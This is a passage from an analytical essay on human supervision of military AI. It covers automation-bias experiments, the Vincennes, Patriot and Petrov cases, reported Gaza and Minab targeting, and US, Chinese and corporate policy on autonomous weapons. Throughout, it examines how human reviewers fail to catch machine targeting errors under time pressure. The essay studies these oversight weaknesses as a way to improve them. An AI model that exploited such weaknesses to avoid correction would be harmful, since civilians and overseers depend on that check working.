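Real reviewers probably could not catch every wrong target, because some will look right to anyone who sees only the data that misled the machine.

Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. One officer could spend six and a half minutes on each of those 50 targets in less than a working day. At 1,000 targets a day, spending the same time on each would take 14 officers on eight-hour shifts. A single officer would have 29 seconds per target and would miss more than four-fifths of the errors. Press reports said that targets from Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, were approved in as little as 20 seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong.

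The illustration also shows how a reviewer can lower accuracy and still prevent harm. Approving every strike is right in 90 cases out of 100. The one-minute reviewer gets 88.5 right, so the pair is less accurate than the machine alone, as in many of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected. But the reviewer also cuts wrong strikes from 10 to 7, while rejecting 4.5 valid targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who would die in the wrong strikes and how badly the army needs to hit the valid targets.

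If the system improves until only 1 target in 100 is wrong, the same reviewer prevents 0.3 wrong strikes per 100 targets and rejects about 5 valid targets. An army under attack might then conclude that the reviewer was the problem and do without one. In the earlier model of two rival states, the remaining errors would count towards the chance that control fails, so poor supervision could hold back a state that had no better alternative.

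### Remedies

Training is the most obvious remedy. The West Point results are encouraging, but nobody randomly assigned people to receive a military education. A little instruction might not be enough, since people with a moderate background in AI relied most on an AI's advice in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. In the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, telling people that a machine can fail did not prevent them from deferring to it. Specific information about testing seems more promising, because the West Point cadets responded to it.

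The evidence on whether AI explanations help people is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an AI's reasons or confidence level. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but this was an association across studies, and they did not report that explanations helped a person and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information eliminated the gap between participants' willingness to act on intelligence from AI and from people.

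Closing that gap is useful when the AI is right, but a persuasive explanation might make a bad strike more likely when it is wrong. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports that explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, which would help whether the AI is right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite research indicating that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

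Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people wait before they see the AI's advice, so that they have time to think, or showing the advice only when someone asks for it. They did not test either measure. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. A pause is likely to help more if the reviewer can use it to check another source, such as a second camera.

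In the illustration, an independent second reviewer who also catches 30 per cent of the remaining errors would reduce the error rate from 7.6 to 5.7 per cent, while rejecting a few more valid targets. This reduction requires the two reviewers to make different mistakes. If both see the same misleading image, or the second knows that the first has approved the target, the benefit could be close to zero.

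None of the military experiments described above tested a second reviewer of this kind, but one gave people a conflicting second opinion. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. About half changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

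The dilemma had no correct answer, and no group of cadets reconsidered it without advice, so some might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the cadets' readiness to change their answers twice suggests that a second opinion can undo the influence of the first without making people more independent. A reviewer who sees both opinions at once, with the evidence for each, might be less likely to follow whichever came last.

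Another option is to divide the work instead of having a person check all of it. A machine could search the images for vehicles while an officer decides whether the vehicles are military and whether civilians are nearby. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned people and AI separate parts in advance, and the average gain in those was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers recommend controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

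### From cadets at screens to crews under fire

Professional experience does not guarantee good supervision. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose a diversion airport, and the AI favoured Hanover, which was running out of capacity. One of the eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover, compared with six, four and three of eight in the groups that used different versions of the AI. In groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance.

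Apart from the Israeli personnel, the participants in the experiments with military themes were members of the public, cadets or trainee officers. Only 4 of the 81 Australian trainees had combat experience. They sat in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, had presumably slept normally, and knew their decisions could not kill anyone. A crew under fire has more reason to be careful but less time, and may fear that hesitating will get it killed. The harder rounds in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggest that pressure increases reliance on advice, but having three fewer seconds to identify a picture is very mild pressure.

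Machines in experiments also give wrong advice more often than any system an army would be likely to field. Holbrook and colleagues' robot disagreed at random, and the aircraft experiments were designed to include wrong advice regularly. If consistent accuracy encourages automation bias, a crew whose system has been right for weeks may catch a smaller share of its errors than cadets did in a short test.

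Real crews have some advantages because they can train for months on one system, learn its typical mistakes and ask another unit for confirmation. Kahn argues that militaries may be able to manage automation bias better than companies because they control how people train and which procedures they follow. But Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, bad strikes can follow even when no individual is biased.

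Armies could measure how well their crews supervise machines by secretly adding known errors to exercises, as airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. The test would be useful only if they ran it late in a night shift, at wartime speed, with a system that had been right all week.

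## Accidents and near misses under human control

Real crews have supervised automatic weapons and warning systems under pressure that no laboratory can reproduce. Some trusted incorrect output from these systems, though in the best-documented case the crew disbelieved output that was correct.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars, computers and displays that tracks many targets at once. Aegis also recorded its data, which allowed the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) to compare the data with what the crew believed.

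Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. A sailor on the *Vincennes* checked the airliner's transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with an identifying code. For almost 90 seconds he left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the plane. The airliner sent only a civilian code, but his equipment picked up a military one, probably from another plane on the ground, and he announced an F-14 fighter.

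One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody pursued the idea. Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. His air-defence adviser wanted to engage it at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The aircraft kept approaching and did not answer repeated warnings. Then another sailor began calling out, and eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. The Aegis data showed it climbing the whole time. The adviser could have seen this on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on without checking. Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision.

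The investigators thought the false reports might be a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they expect. The crew had good reason to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. After an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark* in 1987, commanders had also begun to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at before firing.

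According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the affair would discredit Aegis, so it suited them that the inquiry cleared the equipment. The recordings support that finding, but the design made the crew's job harder. The large screens the senior officers watched could not show altitude. Aegis also could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so a crew that read every display correctly would still have faced an unknown plane that ignored its warnings. The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist thought the last one may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the decision.

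### The Patriot shootings, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds and classifies incoming aircraft and missiles, and can fire at them by itself. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew got no transponder reply that they recognised, and they lacked the communications equipment to check what they saw against other units' data. They had about a minute to decide. They fired because they believed the missile was coming for them, and killed both airmen.

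The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little time spent on false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot units falsely detected a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered launchers brought to readiness, and a battery in automatic mode then fired. Its missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. If that account is right, the officer's order led directly to the launch, although the officer had not decided to shoot at anything.

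The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system had operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

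Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, because a missile would arrive in less than half an hour.

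Petrov knew the system was new and had faults. He also assumed that a real American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed any. He reported a malfunction, although he later said he had been far from certain. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

This is the best-known example of a person preventing harm by doubting a machine. Petrov used knowledge about war that the software lacked. He was also lucky, since his assumption about American strategy could have been wrong and any missiles would still have been too far away for the radars to detect. Other officers stood between him and any decision to launch, so it is uncertain whether a different report would have started a war. Much of the story depends on his own recollections, which became public only in the 1990s.

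### Target lists in Gaza

Petrov had little time because missiles are fast, but in Gaza, by some accounts, commanders created the time pressure themselves. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) examines reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call about Israel's targeting after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The magazines' anonymous military sources said automation had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. One compared the work to a factory, with no time to study a target in depth, and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

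The Lavender system marked people as suspected militants. A source said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. According to +972, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 10 per cent of them wrong, and then approved the routine use of Lavender's lists.

The Israeli military denied in 2024 that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition and the army's own restrictions.

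Both accounts could be partly true, because an army can require an independent check and its officers can still spend only 20 seconds on it. The six intelligence officers the magazines interviewed about Lavender may not have been typical. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected would help settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

### The school in Minab, 2026

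On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The United States has said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard base.

The Minab school stood on land that had once belonged to the base, and American databases still listed it as a military site. For years, satellite images had shown that it had its own walls and entrances, and a playground. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged the change in 2019 but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without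 correcting the entry. Three sources told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The role of AI is less clear. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that by September, Bloomberg's sources said a Pentagon inquiry had also found rushed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Both accounts could be true if people left a false entry in the database and the software passed it on before anyone checked it.

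As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Nobody has publicly established how long that person looked at the target or what Maven displayed. US doctrine includes vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

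*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. The military had time to look again at a building that had been on a list for years, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had to decide within a minute how to respond to an approaching aircraft. But the military used its speed to strike more targets on the first day.

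### What the record leaves out

These cases can't show how often human supervision fails. If crews caught 95 of every 100 machine errors, the public would hear about the five disasters but seldom about the other 95. Petrov's success took years to become known, and an operator dismissing a false track doesn't lead to an inquiry.

The choice of comparison also changes how bad the record looks. The two fatal Patriot mistakes amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. But Patriots engaged only about eleven targets in that war, including the two allied aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. American warships in the Gulf operated beneath more than 1,000 commercial flights a week for over a year before the *Vincennes* shot one down. Most of those flights probably never alarmed anyone, so their safe passage is little evidence of how well crews handled doubtful ones.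 David Carlson, who commanded a frigate near the *Vincennes*, later wrote that he had judged the same airliner to be no threat, but the public knows about his correct judgement only because the *Vincennes* fired.

Human error without AI also has a long record. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in its air war in the Middle East since 2014. In one 2015 case, American forces struck a building in Iraq after mistaking a child being dragged inside by a man for a heavy object. Comparing Minab with a flawless human process would therefore be an unfair test of the software.

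### What armed forces changed afterwards

After disasters like these, armed forces mostly repaired the system and kept using it. If unreliable human control limits the use of military AI, we would expect them to have restricted the system instead.

After the *Vincennes* shooting, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the identification equipment follow a moving target. He also asked for research on stress, and for exercises in which crews had to tell attackers from airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned psychological tests for Aegis operators. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules on when ships could fire. He wanted airliners to climb above 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, which would have made civilians partly responsible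 for avoiding another accident.

Crowe also explained that the Navy should not withdraw the ship, because Iran had Silkworm missiles that could reach their targets within seconds of launch and an Aegis cruiser was the best defence available. The automated system was valuable because there was so little time to respond, which was also why the crew had been unreliable.

The Patriot case comes closest to a restriction. After the Tornado's loss, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that someone had to ready them before they could fire, but a Patriot still killed White ten days later. The Defense Science Board then recommended involving operators more and supporting them with new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, argued that a poorly trained crew leaves a system automatic in practice, whatever its official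 mode. He also argued that supervising such a weapon takes more expertise than operating a simpler one by hand. The Army kept Patriot, and allied countries continued to buy it.

The Soviet military kept its warning satellites too. It revised the software and later added satellites with a different viewing angle, so that a reflection detected by one would not be detected by another. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not filling in his log.

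According to +972 Magazine's sources, the Israeli army found that nine in ten names on its AI-generated list of suspected militants in Gaza were correct. The sources said this persuaded the army to rely on the list and reduce human checking. The army's critics argue that the same figure proves the list was unusable.

After Minab, the US military tightened its human procedures and automated further. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also review and refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so someone has to act on what it flags. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that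 more than 100,000 people were using Maven by September.

Old records caused the failure, so using software to check them is a sensible response. A program that compared the target list with public maps might well have flagged the school, but it would be less useful if too few people were available to investigate its warnings. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. ProPublica found that in the year before the strike, the Trump administration had sidelined a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian deaths.

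Who is harmed may explain part of this pattern. In the two-state model, only harm that a state itself feels counts against deployment. The Navy left its rules for firing unchanged after the *Vincennes* killed foreign civilians, whereas the Army restricted its Patriot launchers in the middle of a war after they killed allied and American airmen. Two cases prove little, and friendly fire is a military problem as well as a moral one if pilots come to fear their own air defences. Still, a fallible weapon may meet much weaker resistance if it mainly endangers the other side's civilians than if it endangers its owner.

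Some makers of new weapons choose to limit automation. In *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, Military Times reports that every Ukrainian drone company it interviewed leaves the final strike decision to a person, because the risk of hitting the wrong target is too high. One developer said automatic targeting would find fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. These companies sell to an army that badly needs drones, so their caution is good evidence that unreliability can limit use. However, this caution comes from doubt about the machine and could fade as the software improves.

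The accident cases are also a biased test of whether fallibility limits deployment, because a weapon that generals rejected as uncontrollable is never deployed and so can't have an accident in use. The cases show what forces do about a system they already depend on, usually during a conflict, when giving it up would hurt them most.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that such repairs by engineers and trainers would be enough for some technologies. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to interrupt.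 He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after several problems coincided. A sailor had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a distant signal to the ship, and the airliner took off late, during a gunfight. None of these alone would have caused the shootdown, and the crew had seven minutes to sort them out.

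Adding safeguards can make matters worse, because every alarm or backup is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also thought that operators of these systems face contradictory demands. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, as Petrov did, while tight coupling requires drilled crews who follow procedure immediately, like the Patriot crews, who acted as they had been trained to.

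Matthijs Maas applies normal accident theory to military AI in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), which draws lessons from the control of nuclear weapons. The inner workings of AI systems are hard to understand, and the systems will interact with other complex systems, including an enemy's. They also act quickly, leaving less time to stop a fault from spreading. Human supervision does not remove these problems, because the supervisor sees only what the system displays, is prone to automation bias, and may have no time to intervene. Maas concludes that many military AI systems will remain susceptible to normal accidents, and that promises of "meaningful human control" are therefore largely inadequate.

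Perrow's argument is strong against the claim that a person in the loop makes a weapon safe. It doesn't show that the person makes no difference, since a supervisor who prevents half of the accidents is still worth having. The argument also fits some cases better than others. In Minab, the databases were complicated, but nothing was tightly coupled until commanders decided to strike so many targets at once. By Perrow's distinction, the strike on the school was probably an ordinary failure to maintain the databases, which is easier to prevent and harder to excuse than the accidents his theory describes.

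Perrow's theory has a weakness, since almost any disaster looks complex and tightly coupled in hindsight. His critics studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews run hazardous technology with few serious accidents, and attributed this safety record to constant training and a culture of reporting mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared the two views using the history of American nuclear forces. He had expected this history to support Perrow's critics, but he found a series of dangerous near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better.

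If Perrow and Maas are right, the most useful safeguard is slack. Commanders could cap the number of strikes per day, require confirmation from an independent sensor, or keep automatic weapons far enough from an enemy's that a fault in one does not trigger the other. Each measure gives up some of the speed that armies buy these systems for. Perrow went further, arguing that societies should abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power because no organisation could run them safely enough.

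### Hold the system back, or take the person out

Amoroso and colleagues think human error is a reason to slow military AI down. They accept that supervisors defer to software, especially in a hurry. An officer who wrongly overrules the system may be blamed personally, while one who approves a bad strike can blame the software. But the researchers note that AI makes mistakes a person would easily catch, so removing the person would remove a safeguard against them. Commanders can end the haste if they caused it, as the sources in Gaza alleged. Amoroso and colleagues want states to write limits into a treaty or, failing that, into their own military manuals.

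Some argue that faster AI doesn't help even where time is short. If software detected a nuclear launch several minutes sooner than people would, officers would still have to verify the warning, because even a very accurate system may occasionally be wrong and a mistake could start a nuclear war. Checking the reasoning of an opaque system might use up the minutes it had saved. This argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons but much weaker for a ship's gun facing a missile, because the crew could be killed while still verifying the threat.

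Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger and exhaustion, which robots don't feel. A robot also doesn't need to protect its own life, so it could hold its fire until it had identified its target. Arkin compares robots with soldiers' actual conduct, and he would deploy them only if they complied with the law more reliably.

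Automating the decision to fire would not necessarily have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, even though the ship's computer had the altitude right and a frightened sailor had it wrong. Crowe considered that an attacker might also climb, follow a civilian route and send a civilian code. A machine ordered to fire at any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles would have fired too. The outcome would have depended on the machine's instructions, which people with the same fears would have written beforehand.

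Engineers could reproduce much of Petrov's reasoning by programming a warning system to wait for confirmation from a second sensor, but they know to do this because the failure has already happened. The case for keeping a person is strongest for failures that nobody has foreseen, and an enemy that is new or trying to deceive the software will cause more of those. Automation is easier to justify for repetitive tasks whose errors are well understood.

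Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under human control without a live supervisor. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without watching the dial, and a commander can likewise control a weapon through limits set before launch. Wood also argues that some definitions of meaningful human control amount to bans on weapons that operate alone, because no such weapon could satisfy them. He assumes that the people who deploy the weapons act in good faith, but they also need good information. A weapon strictly limited to sites on the official target list could have hit the school in Minab without exceeding its limits.

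AI's current performance is a reason to keep people involved, at least in finding targets. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed a great deal since then, and a case for human control based on such figures could fail if accuracy improves.

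Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, suggested in his 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that it may be inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they made fewer mistakes than humans. A machine can't understand what a life is worth or choose to show mercy, and on this view people have a right to have someone who can do both make the decision.

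Defenders of autonomy answer that killing someone with a shell or a landmine is no more respectful than killing them with an autonomous weapon, and that the victims of a mistaken strike would surely have preferred the more accurate weapon. They can add that 20 seconds spent checking whether a target is male is hardly the deliberation Heyns had in mind. This last point is fair, but it is as much an argument against hurried human approval as it is for autonomous weapons. The point about accuracy is harder to answer, because anyone who accepts Heyns's principle must also accept that more innocent people may die as a result. But the principle would still restrain a state whose weapons had become so reliable that arguments based on error no longer applied.

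## What states have promised and done about human control

Governments have promised for more than a decade to keep people in charge of weapons. If rivals' restrictions limit deployment, there should be promises that states made in response to a rival's actions or promises, and that stopped a deployment that was otherwise likely. If doubts about human control limit deployment, there should be promises that officials justified by citing unreliable machines or people. Most official promises so far meet at most one of these conditions.

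### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" lets the department decide case by case how much judgment a weapon needs. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to stay in the loop, though people often describe it as doing one or the other.

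The detailed requirements mostly concern whether a weapon will do what its users expect. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more instructions. Operators need training and controls they can understand.

A new autonomous weapon also needs approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised defences for ships and bases and, since the 2023 revision, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

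Among official texts, the directive is the best evidence that doubts about control affect policy, because its stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It is weak evidence that rivals influence policy, since its requirements are the same whether or not China and Russia have similar rules. A rival's progress could even lead to less caution, because a new Chinese or Russian weapon might create the urgent need that justifies a waiver.

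It is hard to tell whether the directive has kept any weapon out of service. The Pentagon does not routinely publish its senior reviews, so outsiders can't count the refusals. The prospect of a review might also discourage a programme manager from proposing a weapon, which would leave no public record.

The Pentagon can also change the policy easily, because it is an internal directive that doesn't need Congress's approval. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive, so the 2023 text may no longer be current.

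### Orders to move faster

The Trump administration's other orders have mostly pushed the armed forces to adopt AI more quickly. In a January 2026 memo described in Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. He wanted AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

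On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The new command needs authority from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act in time.

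The command's drones may be less autonomous than its name suggests. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build large numbers of affordable "unmanned capabilities", which would include a boat that a sailor steers by radio. But a very large fleet makes autonomy more attractive, because without it the military would have to find and train a pilot for almost every drone.

The officials issued this memo eleven days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. None of the deadlines that Vincent reports depends on what China does. If the United States were holding back because China was, it might have slowed the plan or included conditions about Chinese drones. The plan is consistent with the leaders' understanding as Bessent described it, which leaves both countries free to build and buy such drones.

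### Anthropic's refusal

Doubts about reliability played a larger part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hiebert recounts that the company said it would not license its models for fully autonomous weapons until the models could ensure that the weapons would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and its supporters argued that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should set the limits on a weapon.

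On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors and suppliers. Hours later, according to press reports that Hiebert cites, American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in operations against Iran. Claude was part of the Maven system and helped with intelligence assessments and strike planning. The Pentagon had six months to remove it.

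Anthropic's objection concerned the reliability of the machine rather than the operator, so it would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. Anthropic appealed to the army's own interests as well as to concern for civilians, because an unreliable weapon could also fire on friendly soldiers.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to limit deployment. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the same day, and Elon Musk's xAI also began supplying its model, Grok. Hiebert does not identify any autonomous weapon whose deployment depended on Claude. He reports that legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court, but a win would not force the Pentagon to accept the company's conditions.

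OpenAI's head of national security argued that the company's contract contained a different safeguard. She said the military could reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, whereas autonomous weapons need software that runs on the weapon. Cloud-only access is an obstacle for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so if a cloud model chooses targets before launch and sends them to the drone, which might then need only simple software to finish the attack.

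Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned of "a race to the bottom" if the Pentagon rewards the first company to cross an ethical line. The companies are in a similar position to the two states in the prisoner's dilemma, because a supplier that refuses loses the contract and the military may get its weapon anyway. A supplier's doubts would limit deployment much more if every company with a good enough model shared them.

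### China's stated position

Chinese officials used the dispute to criticise the United States. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about the Pentagon's demands on American companies and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, the ministry's spokesman, replied that people must control all relevant weapons to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He announced no new limit on Chinese weapons.

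China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, took a similar position at the United Nations in June. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he wanted all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times. He also called the military use of AI an irreversible trend.

Taken literally, control "at all times" would rule out any weapon that selects its own targets after launch. But the word "relevant" leaves room for exceptions, and China has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the CCW talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal systems that nobody controls at any stage and nobody can stop, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn in ways people do not expect. A drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off would not meet that description.

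The Chinese military's procurement requests suggest that it wants such drones. Hiebert cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of requests issued since 2022 and found that the military was building prototypes to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. These findings concern prototypes, not deployed weapons, but they do not suggest that China is waiting to see what the United States does.

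The Georgetown researchers also suggest that China's leaders want AI partly because they distrust their own officers. More than half of the military's top officers have been purged since Xi began a corruption crackdown in 2022. If the researchers are right, distrust of people is encouraging automation in China, though the concern is officers' loyalty and honesty rather than how well a tired operator checks a screen. A leader who fears disobedience might prefer software that executes his commands, unless he also fears that someone could hack it.

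### From nuclear weapons to "major" operations

American and Chinese leaders reached their first understanding on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. Both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders did not define control or arrange any verification.

That promise probably didn't prevent anything either country would otherwise have done. The United States had already made a similar commitment on its own in 2022, and there was no public sign that China planned to let a machine order a nuclear strike. Each country had strong reasons to leave this decision to humans whatever the other did. The statement was still useful because it gave both sides the same simple rule, which either could cite if the other seemed to be moving away from it.

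The United States and China widened their talks in 2026. During Trump's visit to China in May, they agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After their leaders' summit in Washington in September, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said the dialogue would meet by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

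The channel could keep a malfunction from starting a war, as the Allied commander's message about the gas at Anzio may have prevented retaliation. A government whose drone had sunk the wrong ship might need to send a similar message within minutes. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

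A good channel could also encourage deployment. If it halved the damage from an accident in the two-state illustration, the expected damage from accidents at a failure rate of one in ten would fall from 6 to 3, and each state would do better by deploying, regardless of what its rival did. The channel wouldn't make accidents less likely, but it might still be worth having, since both sides may deploy anyway.

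Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November goes further than the earlier statements because it covers conventional war. However, he described the understanding inconsistently in a television interview quoted by AsiaOne. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched" without human involvement.

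The first version could rule out most autonomous weapons by requiring a person to approve every shot, while the last might require only that a person give the order to begin.

China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither version. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it describes no agreement on military operations. Short official accounts leave out a lot, so Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But it would be difficult to accuse China of breaking a promise it has not publicly acknowledged.

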